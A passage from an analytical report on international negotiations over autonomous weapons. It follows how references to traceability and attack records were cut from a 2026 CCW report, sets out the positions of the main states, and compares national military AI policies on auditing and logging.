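The negotiators also removed references to design and development. This may matter almost as much for the condition, because a manufacturer has to build the recorder into the drone before anyone launches it. Human Rights Watch does not list the paragraph on investigations among the cuts, which suggests some version of it survived.

| Text | Investigating incidents | Traceability |
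|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Draft of December 2025 | States "must" have effective internal mechanisms | Not mentioned, and no duty to keep records |
| Draft of July 2026 | The same duty | Included, along with explainability |
| Revised draft of 3 September 2026 | Shortened | Included, without explainability |
| Final report of 4 September 2026 | Probably kept in a short form | Removed |

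### What the main parties want

The governments that accepted the September report disagreed about its purpose. Russia told a preparatory meeting later that month that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. Its statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another machine-made transcript. Russia's position leaves little room for an international rule on records, because such a rule would limit how states build and run their weapons.

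The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2025 it argued that "human control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, and that the group should spell out existing rules and practical ways of following them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The American view is more compatible with the condition than the Russian one, but a government that keeps excellent logs voluntarily can stop whenever it likes.

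Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, joined the consensus with reservations. Its delegate said on 4 September that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. She added that the text created no new legal obligations and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, according to the United Nations transcript.

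The reservation about source code would limit what outsiders could learn, though Türkiye could still give its own investigators everything they needed. If a Turkish-made drone mistook a lorry for a troop carrier, a foreign or international inquiry might receive the log but not the recognition model or the images used to train it. Investigators could see that the software had made an error but could not rerun it to find out why. Türkiye's statement would not require it to admit even inspectors with security clearance.

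The states seeking a treaty argue that existing law was not written for machines that select targets. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them at the November conference. Austria had warned in September that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disputes. By then, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations. In November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, which the Jurist describes as the number of states that support negotiations or are open to them. Neither total measures support for traceability, and a binding treaty could easily omit any mention of records.

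The ICRC also wants a binding treaty. In its August paper, it accepted the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked states to add two rules, neither of which concerns evidence. The first is its proposed ban on targeting people. The second would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, so it would prohibit attacking a civilian bus that soldiers are using for the day.

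### The November conference

At their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November, the CCW's members had to decide what to do with the report. A group of seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Both plans aimed for a protocol, a treaty attached to the CCW that binds the states that join it. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

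On 21 November the conference gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Jurist attributes the postponement to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument straight away.

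The new mandate gives supporters of the condition another chance to propose a duty to keep records. Utrecht University's sentence would be an obvious starting point, especially if it were extended to cover human decisions. But the group still works by consensus, so the states that objected to traceability in September can object again. The text's legal force is also undecided, so governments might accept detailed rules on logs if they expected the text to be voluntary, then resist making those rules binding.

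### National policies and voluntary declarations

A state can apply the condition to its own weapons without a treaty. The closest existing procedure is in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The directive binds the American armed forces, but outsiders have no right to enforce it. It requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It also contains the requirement for auditing and explanation that Deveraux calls ambitious.

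This procedure could stop a weapon, but it does not test whether an incident could be analyzed afterward, as the condition would. Officials might be able to audit the imaginary drone's code, training images and test results, and still approve a version that destroys all record of its flight when it explodes. The "traceable" principle in the Pentagon's AI ethics policy likewise concerns whether staff understand how a system was developed and can audit its methods and documentation. Britain used the word in much the same way in Geneva.

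Some weapons can also avoid the review. Crew-supervised guns that defend ships are generally exempt. More importantly, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon can also change the directive itself, although Congress requires it to report changes. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to adopt AI faster and remove internal obstacles. Because the review exists only in departmental policy, such pressure could weaken it.

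The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, extends similar ideas to more than 50 states. It says relevant defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data and documentation behind military AI. It also calls for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and its auditors would work for the force that owns the weapon.

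NATO's members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, "explainability and traceability", is a commitment that AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review methods and procedures. NATO's members decide for themselves which weapons to field, so the principle cannot stop a national army from issuing a drone that leaves no evidence.

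Britain's defence ministry published five principles for military AI in 2022, including human responsibility and understanding. In November 2024 it issued a directive, JSP 936, that turns them into instructions for its staff. Parts of the ministry must have senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI, and project teams must assess and manage risks throughout a system's life. An investigator could use those risk assessments to find out who had known about the drone's trouble with lorries, but not what its sensors had detected on the day of the attack.

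The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are intergovernmental meetings that began in 2023. The most recent took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its voluntary principles cover human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed them, and neither the United States nor China did. About 60 countries had endorsed the document from the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024.

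| Policy | Does it bind? | Would it give investigators records? | Could failure stop fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Defense Department | Mainly on design and testing | Yes, if officials reject the weapon, but there are exemptions and waivers |
| Political Declaration | No | Documentation for a state's own defence staff | No |
| NATO principles | Politically, not legally | Possibly, through national reviews | No |
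| British policy and JSP 936 | Yes, within the defence ministry | Risk assessments and the names of responsible officers | Possibly, through internal approval, but not for lack of an attack record |
| REAIM, 2026 | No | No specific duty | No |

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging in some civilian AI systems, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company might therefore have to build logging into software that screens job applicants, while the Act would require nothing of the software it sells for choosing military targets.
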